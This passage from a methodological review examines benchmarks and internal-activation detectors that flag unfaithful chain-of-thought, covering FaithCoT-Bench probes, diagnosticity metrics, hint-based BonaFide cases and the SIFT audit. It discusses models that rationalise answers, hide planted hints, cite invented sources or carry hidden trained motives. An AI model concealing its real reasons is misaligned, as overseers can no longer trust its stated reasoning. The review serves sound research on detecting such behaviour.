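$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles whose best layer does at least as well}}{B+1}$$

If 3 of 200 shuffles match the real result, $p$ is 4/201, or about 0.02.

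| Texts | Llama, AUROC | Llama, p | Qwen, AUROC | Qwen, p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 0.709 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.616 | 0.32 |
| Right answers | 0.759 | 0.19 | 0.701 | 0.014 |

The highest AUROC in the table, 0.759, is not significant. Llama has only 26 unfaithful texts with right answers, and the version of the probe that the researchers used for the permutation test scored 0.679. Papers that report the best layer without such a test could easily present a figure like 0.759 as a success.

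On Llama's wrong answers, the probe still reached 0.67 when the researchers chose the layer without looking at the test data. Probes trained on wrong answers failed on right ones, and vice versa (0.52 to 0.57, none significant). The researchers suggest that unfaithful errors and rationalised right answers are different phenomena inside the model. The samples are too small to establish this, but if true, it would be a reason to doubt that one probe can detect both.

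For Llama's 144 texts with wrong answers, the judge's scores and the probe's were almost uncorrelated. The judge had an AUROC of 0.599 and the probe 0.656, while averaging their scores gave 0.699. So the probe's scores contained information that this judge's scores lacked.

That doesn't mean it found something missing from the text. Let $y$ be the annotators' label, $t$ everything they saw, and $h$ the model's activations. If the annotators used only what they saw, then

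$$P(y \mid t, h) = P(y \mid t)$$

and activations can't improve on the best possible use of the text. When a probe beats a judge on these labels, the activations may be a better summary of the text than the judge's reading of it, or training on the labels may have taught the probe the annotators' habits. A benchmark of this kind can show that an internal detector is useful as a reader, but in principle it can't show the benefit of looking inside the model. Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge a practical version of this point, which is that they didn't test a stronger text classifier with the same training.

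### Rationalisations made to order

Because there are only 340 unfaithful texts, many researchers will want to produce more. Angdembay and colleagues tested two ways to create artificial ones. They trained probes on the artificial cases, then applied the probes to the annotated texts.

In the simpler version, the model receives a maths problem with its correct answer and an instruction to write convincing reasoning that leads to that answer. The faithful counterparts are the model's own correct solutions. The researchers removed the instruction before recording activations, so that a probe couldn't just detect the instruction. Probes separated the two kinds of text significantly better than chance in all seven models tested, with AUROCs of up to 0.81 on held-out texts.

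The other version used the hint-induced flips described above. It gave 185 unfaithful texts for Llama and 70 for Qwen, and probes again separated them well from genuine solutions (0.752 and 0.835). Much of this separation came from the problems themselves, since a probe given only the question reached 0.646 and 0.664.

The next table gives the results on the human labels, averaged over all layers so that nobody had to choose one.

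| Probe trained on | Tested on | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed rationalisations | Wrong answers | 0.431 | not given |
| Instructed rationalisations | Right answers | 0.557 | 0.517 |
| Hint-induced flips | Wrong answers | 0.616 | 0.484 |
| Hint-induced flips | Right answers | 0.555 | 0.425 |

Only the 0.616 result is significant ($p$ = 0.017, or 0.034 after correction for the two main tests the researchers specified in advance). The instructed rationalisations were the easiest to produce in quantity, but probes trained on them learned nothing detectable about the annotated texts. Anyone who trains a detector by telling a model to rationalise therefore risks building one that recognises a model following an instruction to argue for something, even with the instruction removed.

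The positive result is modest and depends on the material. When the researchers took the hints from logic puzzles instead of maths problems, Llama's probes no longer transferred and Qwen's transferred weakly (0.553). The hint labels are also noisy. In a fresh attempt without the hint, Llama solved 59% of the problems on which the hint had supposedly changed its answer, so many of those changes may have been due to chance. When the researchers limited the test to problems that the model failed repeatedly, the result was about the same size (0.596), but with only 47 such problems it was no longer statistically significant.

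The result is modest, but two controls make it unlikely that the probe merely detected hard problems or a style of writing. A probe given only the questions didn't transfer (0.413), and neither did a classifier trained on the words of the texts (0.476).

Oddly, though, texts that all end in right answers help to identify unfaithful texts that end in wrong ones. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that in both cases the stated reasoning did not produce an answer the model would have reached by itself. This is true of the hinted texts, at least where the answer didn't flip by chance, but it is a guess for the annotated ones. The activations could also reflect an argument that doesn't quite support its conclusion. A model defending an answer it can't derive would often produce such an argument, and annotators who look for skipped steps would flag it.

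### What this means for internal detectors

The headline scores of CIE-Scorer and VERITAS are calculated over right and wrong answers together, so they may partly measure how well the methods detect wrong answers. A rule that calls every wrong answer unfaithful and every right one faithful has a balanced accuracy of about 0.70 on the whole benchmark, while VERITAS averaged 0.72 with one reader model and 0.70 with the other across its four datasets. The same rule is about 69% accurate on the two open models' texts, and CIE-Scorer was 69 to 78% accurate on Llama's. These comparisons are rough because some of the rule's success comes from differences between datasets, which a detector tested on one dataset at a time can't exploit. For example, biomedical questions make up 29% of the wrong answers and 1.5% of the right ones.

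Neither detector receives the answer key, but activations contain information about errors, as Sarfati and colleagues showed with a probe and Zhao and colleagues showed with graphs. When error and unfaithfulness go together in the training labels, a network can predict those labels better by using signs of error in the activations, and Shen and colleagues' training loss does not penalize this.

The remedy takes little work. Researchers can report AUROC separately for right and wrong answers, as the audit does for the judge, or count only pairs of texts whose answers are both right or both wrong. They could also compare faithful and unfaithful texts that give the same answer to the same question, which would remove differences in difficulty too. Many existing scores could be recomputed this way from stored predictions. Until somebody does so, it isn't clear how much, if any, of the detectors'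 lead over other methods comes from detecting unfaithfulness.

### The case for human labels

Despite these problems, human labels have the advantage over other kinds of ground truth that they cover ordinary questions, where nobody planted a cause. The failure of instructed rationalisations shows that an artificial substitute can easily miss the real phenomenon, or at least what readers take it to be.

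Some signs in a text are also evidence about the process that produced it. If the steps support one option and the model chooses another, the answer can't have come from those steps alone. In one of the benchmark's examples, a model had to complete the name of a man called Bernie who became famous in New York in the 1980s. It correctly chose "Goetz", but justified the choice with a garbled story about people biting each other on the subway. The model most likely associated the name with the description and made up the story to fit. An expert can notice this without seeing any activations. But a coherent explanation doesn't show that the model reached its answer that way, so a label of "unfaithful" probably deserves more trust than a label of "faithful".

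Angdembay and colleagues also argue that the labels' link with correctness is not purely an artefact. The benchmark has a separate yes-or-no label for faithfulness, which doesn't mention correctness, and the contrast between right and wrong answers remains when they use it instead of the four-way code. This suggests that the four-way coding doesn't create the link, but the same annotators assigned both labels, and wrong answers could have influenced either. The transfer from hint-induced flips is better support, because a probe trained without human labels agreed with the annotators slightly more often than chance on the half of the data where the text measures failed.

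Testing the annotators directly would be more informative than any of this. Researchers could mix hint-induced flips with genuine solutions to the same problems, remove the hints, and ask the annotators to label the texts by the usual rules. In the example Angdembay and colleagues print, Llama first gives the wrong answer to an algebra problem, then derives the hinted answer without a visible flaw. If the annotators called most such texts faithful, a detector could agree with them perfectly and still miss the cases where the hint determined the answer.

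## Testing the scores on models and prompts with a known cause

Researchers can test a score without relying on readers' judgements if they control what causes the answer. For example, they can change a fact the answer depends on, plant a hint in the prompt or train a model to follow a rule. Because they know the cause in advance, they can check whether the score separates true reasons from false ones.

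### Diagnosticity

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) proposed a way to evaluate faithfulness metrics. The explanations in the study gave each input word an importance score, and existing metrics disagreed about these explanations. For one sentence from a film review, LIME's explanation ranked best of four under one metric and worst under another.

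To decide which metrics to trust, they defined diagnosticity, the probability that a metric puts two explanations of the same answer in the right order:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here $u \succ v$ means that explanation $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that metric $F$ rates it as more faithful. Guessing gives 0.5. Here is an invented example with four pairs:

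| Pair | Score of the faithful explanation | Score of the unfaithful one | Right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.55 | No |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Yes |

The diagnosticity is 3/4. AUROC compares every faithful explanation with every unfaithful one, and the metric gets 10 of those 16 comparisons right, so its AUROC is about 0.63. Diagnosticity is the easier test because both explanations in a pair are about the same question. A metric can do well on it even if no single threshold separates faithful from unfaithful explanations across questions.

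Chan and colleagues noticed a paradox. To estimate diagnosticity, researchers need pairs whose order they know, but knowing the order seems to require a metric they already trust. They settled for pairs that are very probably in the right order, and proved that if each pair has a chance below $\varepsilon$ of being the wrong way round, the estimate is off by less than $\varepsilon$. Suppose a metric orders a share $D$ of all pairs correctly and a share $f$ of the pairs are upside down. Then

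$$D_{\text{observed}} = (1-f)\,D + f\,(1-D)$$

With $D = 0.8$ and $f = 0.05$, the observed value is 0.77. With $f = 0.5$, every metric scores 0.5, and when $f$ is above 0.5, a good metric scores worse than a bad one.

The unfaithful explanation in each pair gave every word a random score, and the other came from LIME or a similar method. Of six metrics, the two best measured how much probability the predicted class lost when the most important words were deleted, or when only those words remained. The two worst depended on whether the prediction flipped.

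The test's design may partly explain the good results. One of the methods that supplied the "faithful" explanations scores each word by how much the probability falls when that word is deleted, which is close to what the first of the two best metrics measures. Random numbers are also easy to distinguish from real explanations. A metric that can tell them from LIME's scores might still fail to distinguish two explanations that are both related to the input.

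### Two explanations for the same answer

Testing a metric for written explanations requires a better baseline than random words. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) created one by withholding information from the explanation writer. The task was to say whether one sentence follows from another. The explanation writer was normally given both sentences and the verdict, but for the unfaithful versions it was given only one of the three. An explanation written from the verdict alone could only by luck describe how the sentences led to that verdict, so a good metric should rate it lower. The paper notes that having all three doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation.

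*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, by Zaman and Srivastava, presents a testbed called Causal Diagnosticity. It uses pairs of explanations that are equally fluent and differ only in the fact they cite. In one example, the model learns that the baseball player Satchel Paige plays hurling professionally. When asked whether he plays baseball professionally, it answers no. A second version of the model could learn instead that he plays cricket, and it would also answer no. The explanation "he plays hurling, not baseball" is then faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second, although both give the same answer.

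There are four tasks:

- **Fact-checking** uses questions like the one about Paige.
- **Analogy** changes the capitals of countries.
- **Counting** moves objects between categories. How many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits? The answer is 2, and it stays 2 if the model learns that a countertop is a fruit and a grape is furniture. The task has 1,000 questions.
- **Multi-hop reasoning** changes one fact in a chain of several. It has 200 questions, which GPT-4o helped to write and the researchers checked by hand.

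In the main experiments, the researchers put the new fact at the top of the prompt and asked the model to use it, without altering the model's weights. They wrote the explanations themselves or took them from templates and GPT-4o, so that each one would cite the intended fact.

The table gives the diagnosticity for Qwen 2.5 7B, then for Gemma 2 9B. Early answering, filler tokens, added mistakes and paraphrasing are versions of Lanham and colleagues' edits, scored by the change in the answer's probability. Simulatability measures whether the explanation lets a smaller model predict the answer.

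| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, post-hoc | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.438 / 0.658 |
| Simulatability | 0.501 / 0.507 | 0.501 / 0.501 | 0.499 / 0.500 | 0.502 / 0.512 |
| Early answering | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.534 / 0.859 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 |
| Filler tokens | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.561 / 0.810 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 |
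| Added mistakes | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.590 / 0.639 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.535 / 0.430 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.448 / 0.525 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.442 / 0.488 |

Only the filler tokens test, which replaces the explanation with dots, beat chance on every task with both models. Simulatability stayed at 0.5, presumably because it gives a yes-or-no result and most pairs tie. The yes-or-no versions of the other tests also stayed near 0.5 with Qwen, while the versions that use probabilities gained up to 0.33.

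CC-SHAP, which compares how much each word of the question contributed to the answer and to the explanation, did poorly outside the analogy task. This is weaker evidence against CC-SHAP than it looks, because Zaman and Srivastava kept the sentence with the new fact fixed while computing the scores. CC-SHAP therefore did not measure the contribution of the words that decided the answer, and could detect the difference only indirectly, from how the model used the rest of the question.

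The experiments also left out CaF, CIE-Scorer and VERITAS. The testbed could in principle evaluate all three, because it accepts any metric that can score a single explanation somebody else has written. Until that happens, the disagreement between CaF and CC-SHAP on the Gemma models remains unresolved.

### Why replacing an explanation with dots worked

The success of filler tokens probably has little to do with whether the model used the explanation. For an explanation $e$ and an answer $a$, the metric is

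$$\text{score}(e) = P(a \mid e) - P(a \mid \text{dots})$$

The replacement turns two explanations of similar length into almost the same row of dots. If both support the same answer, the second term is nearly equal, and the metric ranks them by the first term alone, which is the model's confidence after reading the explanation. Zaman and Srivastava also tried replacing every explanation, whatever its length, with the same short string of dots. This made the second term identical for the pair, and diagnosticity rose on three of the four tasks.

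So the metric mostly detects which explanation makes the model more confident. In the main experiments, one explanation repeats a fact from the prompt and the other contradicts it. The contradiction would plausibly lower the model's confidence regardless of what caused its answer.

Two further experiments on Qwen support this reading. In one, the researchers used an editing method called MEMIT to change the facts in the model's weights instead of in the prompt. The diagnosticity of filler tokens fell from 0.828 to 0.498 on fact-checking and from 0.630 to 0.496 on counting, but rose from 0.561 to 0.768 on analogies. Failed edits could explain the drop on fact-checking. They are less likely to explain the drop on counting, where the researchers checked the edits and found that they worked better than the sentences in the prompt.

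In the other, Qwen wrote its own explanations after reading the new facts. The filler-tokens metric then scored between 0.485 and 0.528 on the four tasks, and paraphrasing became the best metric. Zaman and Srivastava report that the overall differences between the two kinds of explanation weren't significant, and that the model's own explanations often failed to reflect the new facts in two of the tasks. But a metric meant for model-written explanations should do better than chance on at least some of them.

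The check on the edits raises another problem. The researchers measured the model's perplexity on each explanation, which is lower for more predictable text, and expected it to be lower for the faithful one. On fact-checking, this was true of nearly all pairs. A metric that simply favoured the explanation with lower perplexity would therefore have a higher diagnosticity on this task than every metric in the table.

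On analogies, the faithful explanation was the less surprising one in under half of the pairs. Zaman and Srivastava attribute this to conflict with well-known facts such as the names of capitals. If the check is right, more than half of these labels may be reversed, and by the formula above, the highest scores in the table are as suspect as the lowest. CC-SHAP scored 0.939 for Gemma and 0.318 for Qwen, which can't both indicate that the metric works. MEMIT made the edits on this task more reliable, and with it CC-SHAP's score for Qwen's post-hoc explanations fell to 0.130. Edits were also more reliable in larger Qwen models, yet with the 72-billion-parameter version, filler tokens scored 0.218 on analogies and 0.903 on counting.

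The unfaithful explanations in this testbed always state something that the edited model should consider false, but a real rationalisation may be false only about how the model worked, as Claude's account of carrying the one was. A metric could therefore do very well on Causal Diagnosticity by checking whether the model agrees with an explanation, and still miss this kind of unfaithfulness entirely.

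### A planted hint in every prompt

Putting a hint in the prompt is an older way to give a model's answer a known cause. BonaFide, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues published in 2026, uses hints to label chains of thought. Wang and colleagues tested VERITAS on part of BonaFide. By their description, its questions come from SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions), Humanity's Last Exam and DDXPlus (medical diagnoses), and each comes with a hint towards a wrong answer. The hint may be a user's opinion, metadata, a validator's output, an error message, a security audit or information from unauthorised access. That part includes only chains of thought that end in the hinted answer.

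Every answer in this part of BonaFide is wrong, so a detector can't use correctness to separate the 127 faithful texts from the 889 unfaithful ones. This removes the problem that Angdembay and colleagues found in FaithCoT-Bench, where a detector of wrong answers scores fairly well.

The unfaithful class includes texts that omit the hint and texts that attribute the answer to an invented source. The invented sources are useful because Zaman and Srivastava's objection, that a text without the hint may only be incomplete, does not apply to them. A text that attributes the answer to a medical guideline that was never consulted gives a false cause, which is worse than leaving one out. Separate results for omissions and inventions would be more informative than a single figure.

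However, the hint is meant to be the cause in both classes, and the label depends only on whether the text admits it. These cases therefore test for concealment rather than influence. An admission is visible in the text, so the natural baseline for VERITAS here would be a search for words that refer to the hint.

To test for influence as well, researchers would need to add cases in which the hint made no difference. BonaFide's medical questions may be a good source of them, because a model choosing among a few likely diagnoses might have made the same mistake without the hint.

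### Verdicts that should change and verdicts that shouldn't

A detector that has learned to recognise faithful reasoning should give the same result after a harmless rewording and a different one after a change that makes the reasoning unfaithful. Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) tested for both in *SIFT*. They made 14,996 chains of thought from 750 questions in mathematics, common sense and mixed reasoning by varying the prompt or the text.

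Seven kinds of variation are supposed to preserve the label: paraphrasing, reordering independent steps, changing the format of a hint, translating between English and Turkish, and changing the token budget, the model family or the subject. Three other kinds are supposed to reverse it: planting a decisive cue that the text doesn't mention, making the text mention the cue, and truncating the reasoning. Human auditors checked the labels, with a reported agreement of about 0.80.

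Their own detector, also called SIFT, uses only the model's internals. It records the hidden state $H_{\ell,t}$ at every layer $\ell$ and step $t$ and measures, among other things, how far it moves from one layer to the next and from one step to the next:

$$v_{\ell,t} = \lVert H_{\ell+1,t} - H_{\ell,t}\rVert, \qquad d_{\ell,t} = \lVert H_{\ell,t+1} - H_{\ell,t}\rVert$$

Another feature measures how strongly the first half of the reasoning already points towards the final answer. A neural network learns to predict the label from these features, and its training discourages rules that work for only some of the variations. SIFT can also withhold a verdict when a text is unlike its training data. Like VERITAS, it does not compare the activations with a separate representation of the text.

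The table shows the AUROC on familiar data and after three kinds of change. The last two columns give the share of verdicts that changed even though the label didn't, and how much of that share Mohammad and colleagues attribute to training the same detector with a different random seed.

| Detector | Familiar data | New subject | New model | New language | Verdicts changed | Due to the seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
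| Mentions of the cue | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.310 | 0.093 |
| Response to edits | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.280 | 0.084 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.250 | 0.075 |
| Behaviour and internals combined | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.270 | 0.081 |
| Stability of attention | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.282 | 0.232 |
| SIFT | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.102 | 0.028 |

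The two behavioural detectors were the most accurate on familiar data but lost the most accuracy on other data. Part of their lead on familiar data is unsurprising, because the researchers set the labels partly by planting a cue and mentioning it. The probe and SIFT were less accurate on familiar data but kept more of their accuracy on other data. If the figures are sound, they modestly support looking inside the model.

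There are reasons to doubt the paper's results. Its headline finding is that random seeds, rather than the changes to the data, cause over 80% of the instability, but its table shows this only for the attention-based detector (82%). For the others, the seed accounts for 27 to 30%, so the changes to the data matter more. The share is exactly 30% for four detectors, which is odd for separate measurements.

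The overall score has a similar problem. Mohammad and colleagues define it as

$$\text{MFS} = \kappa\cdot\frac{2(1-\text{IVR})\,\text{AS}}{(1-\text{IVR})+\text{AS}}$$

where $\kappa$ is the share of texts that receive a verdict, IVR the share of verdicts that change when they shouldn't, and AS the share that change correctly when they should. SIFT gives a verdict on 49% of texts, with an IVR of 0.10 and an AS of 0.76. The formula then gives 0.40, where the paper reports 0.72. Applied to all six detectors, it puts SIFT last. The paper also gives SIFT the same IVR, AS and overall score with and without the option to withhold a verdict.

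Outside researchers can use two of the eight models, Claude 3 and GPT-4o, only through interfaces that don't reveal hidden states, so it is unclear what a detector of hidden states could have read from them. The estimate of sensitivity to real changes is also based on only three pairs for planting a cue and three for mentioning one.

By the paper's own account, SIFT has little advantage. Averaging four copies of the combined detector, trained with different seeds, brought its overall score to 0.71. When both methods gave verdicts on 70% of the texts, their scores of 0.64 and 0.62 did not differ significantly. Mohammad and colleagues present their work mainly as a way to audit detectors, which seems the right emphasis. Future tests of CIE-Scorer or VERITAS could adopt the two requirements without relying on these results.

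One of the variations uses a chain of thought from a different model family, which comes from a different process even if auditors give it the same label. Mohammad and colleagues checked whether the label stayed the same, but acknowledge that the underlying mechanism may have changed. A detector that reads internals might then correctly give a different result, which the test would count as an error.

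### Rules learned in training

Training can introduce a cause that isn't described in the prompt. Two examples are Singhal and Kumar's Gemma model, which hides its use of hints, and the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive. But a discrepancy score needs a comparison between a true and a false explanation of the same answer, which neither model provides.

Causal Diagnosticity lacks unfaithful explanations that contain no false facts, and two models trained on different rules could provide them. For example, one copy of a small model could learn to approve loans for applicants who earn more than 40,000, while another copy learns to approve loans for those who have never missed a payment. Both would approve an applicant who earns 60,000 and has never missed a payment. "She earns enough" would be true in either case, but it would be an unfaithful explanation of the second model's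 decision, which depends only on her payment history.

Researchers can check whether the training worked by testing both models on applicants for whom the two rules give different answers. If the income model approves 97 of 100 high earners with missed payments and the other model approves 4, both have learned roughly the intended rule. Researchers can then test the scores on applicants for whom the rules give the same answer. For internal methods, they can also check that income affects the income model's answer through its activations and has little effect in the other model.

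However, narrow training probably makes the cause unusually easy to find. A model trained to apply one rule to thousands of applicants may represent that rule more strongly and more separately than an ordinary model represents any single influence on its answers. Training can also teach the model how to describe its decisions, particularly if the training data include explanations. A detector's success on such a model is therefore better treated as an upper limit on how well it would work elsewhere.

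Researchers can instead build the known causes into the data. *LIBERTy*, a benchmark for explanations that cite concepts, starts from an explicit causal model of how a text comes about. When researchers change one concept, the causal model updates everything that depends on it, and a language model then writes the new version of the text. In a hypothetical CV-screening example, changing an applicant's education might also change their first job. Researchers can then measure the concept's effect by comparing the tested model's answers on the two texts, without editing or training that model.

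*LIBERTy* has datasets for disease detection, CV screening and predicting workplace violence, and its evaluation covers five models. It found that demographic concepts affect proprietary models much less than other models, probably because of post-training. A model's claim that gender had no influence could therefore be accurate for one model and false for another. The method measures the size of a concept's effect but not its path through the model, so it can expose a false reason more easily than a false account of the steps.

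### Checking that the planted cause did the work

A constructed label is correct only if the model used the planted cause. In Causal Diagnosticity, low perplexity suggests that the model accepts a fact, but not that it used the fact to answer. In the Paige example, however, an unedited model that knows Paige would answer that he played baseball, so a "no" is evidence that the new fact took effect.

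The counting example has no such safeguard, because 2 is the right answer both before and after the edit. The model could ignore the new facts and go on counting the grape and the kiwifruit as it always did. The explanation labelled unfaithful would then be the true one. Researchers could detect this by making each half of the edit alone:

| What the model learns | Answer if it uses the new facts | Answer if it ignores them |
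|---|---|---|
| A countertop is a fruit | 3 | 2 |
| A grape is furniture | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

A model that answers 3 and 1 to the first two versions probably uses both facts in the third as well. The test should leave out questions on which the model doesn't give those answers, and report the share left out with the results.

In an edited model, the old knowledge may still influence the answer alongside the new. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, by Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, describes a method that could help check for this. It erases the information in a reasoning step from the model's weights and measures the effect on the model's prediction. Researchers could use it to erase the old fact that a grape is a fruit. If the answer changes, the model was still using that fact. They would also need to erase an unrelated fact for comparison,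 since unlearning can do general damage. If erasing either the old or the new fact alone changes nothing but erasing both changes the answer, then either fact was enough to produce it. An explanation that names only one of them would be incomplete, and labeling it simply faithful or unfaithful would be misleading.

### Marks left by the construction

A detector can also succeed by recognising how researchers made the test cases. It might respond to a contradiction between prompt and explanation, to surprising wording, or to the style of the model that wrote the unfaithful versions. The audit of FaithCoT-Bench points to this risk. Its probes could identify rationalisations written on instruction but showed no detectable ability to classify the texts that annotators had judged.

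A crossed design deals with part of the problem. Suppose explanation 1 cites hurling and explanation 2 cites cricket. Researchers score both explanations in the model that learned about hurling and in the model that learned about cricket, so each explanation is faithful in one model and unfaithful in the other. A metric that always rates explanation 1 higher, because of its wording or any other fixed property, is right in only one of the two models, so its diagnosticity is 0.5.

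A metric can pass the crossed design without measuring faithfulness if it tracks something else that varies with the model. Perplexity would pass, for instance, because the word "hurling" is likely under one model and unlikely under the other. Researchers should therefore report perplexity's diagnosticity alongside that of every other metric, and count only an improvement over it as evidence of faithfulness. For hint experiments, the equivalent baseline is a classifier that takes the prompt and explanation as input and is trained on the same labels as the internal detector.

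Signs of unfaithfulness differ with how the test cases were constructed, so transfer between constructions is a more demanding test. Researchers could train CIE-Scorer or VERITAS on hinted answers, then apply it to edited facts and to the two loan models without changing anything, including its threshold. They would need to keep the share of unfaithful cases the same or report AUROC, since BonaFide's 87.5% results from how its cases were selected and doesn't measure how often models are unfaithful in ordinary use. A detector that works only on hinted answers may still be useful when hints are the main concern.
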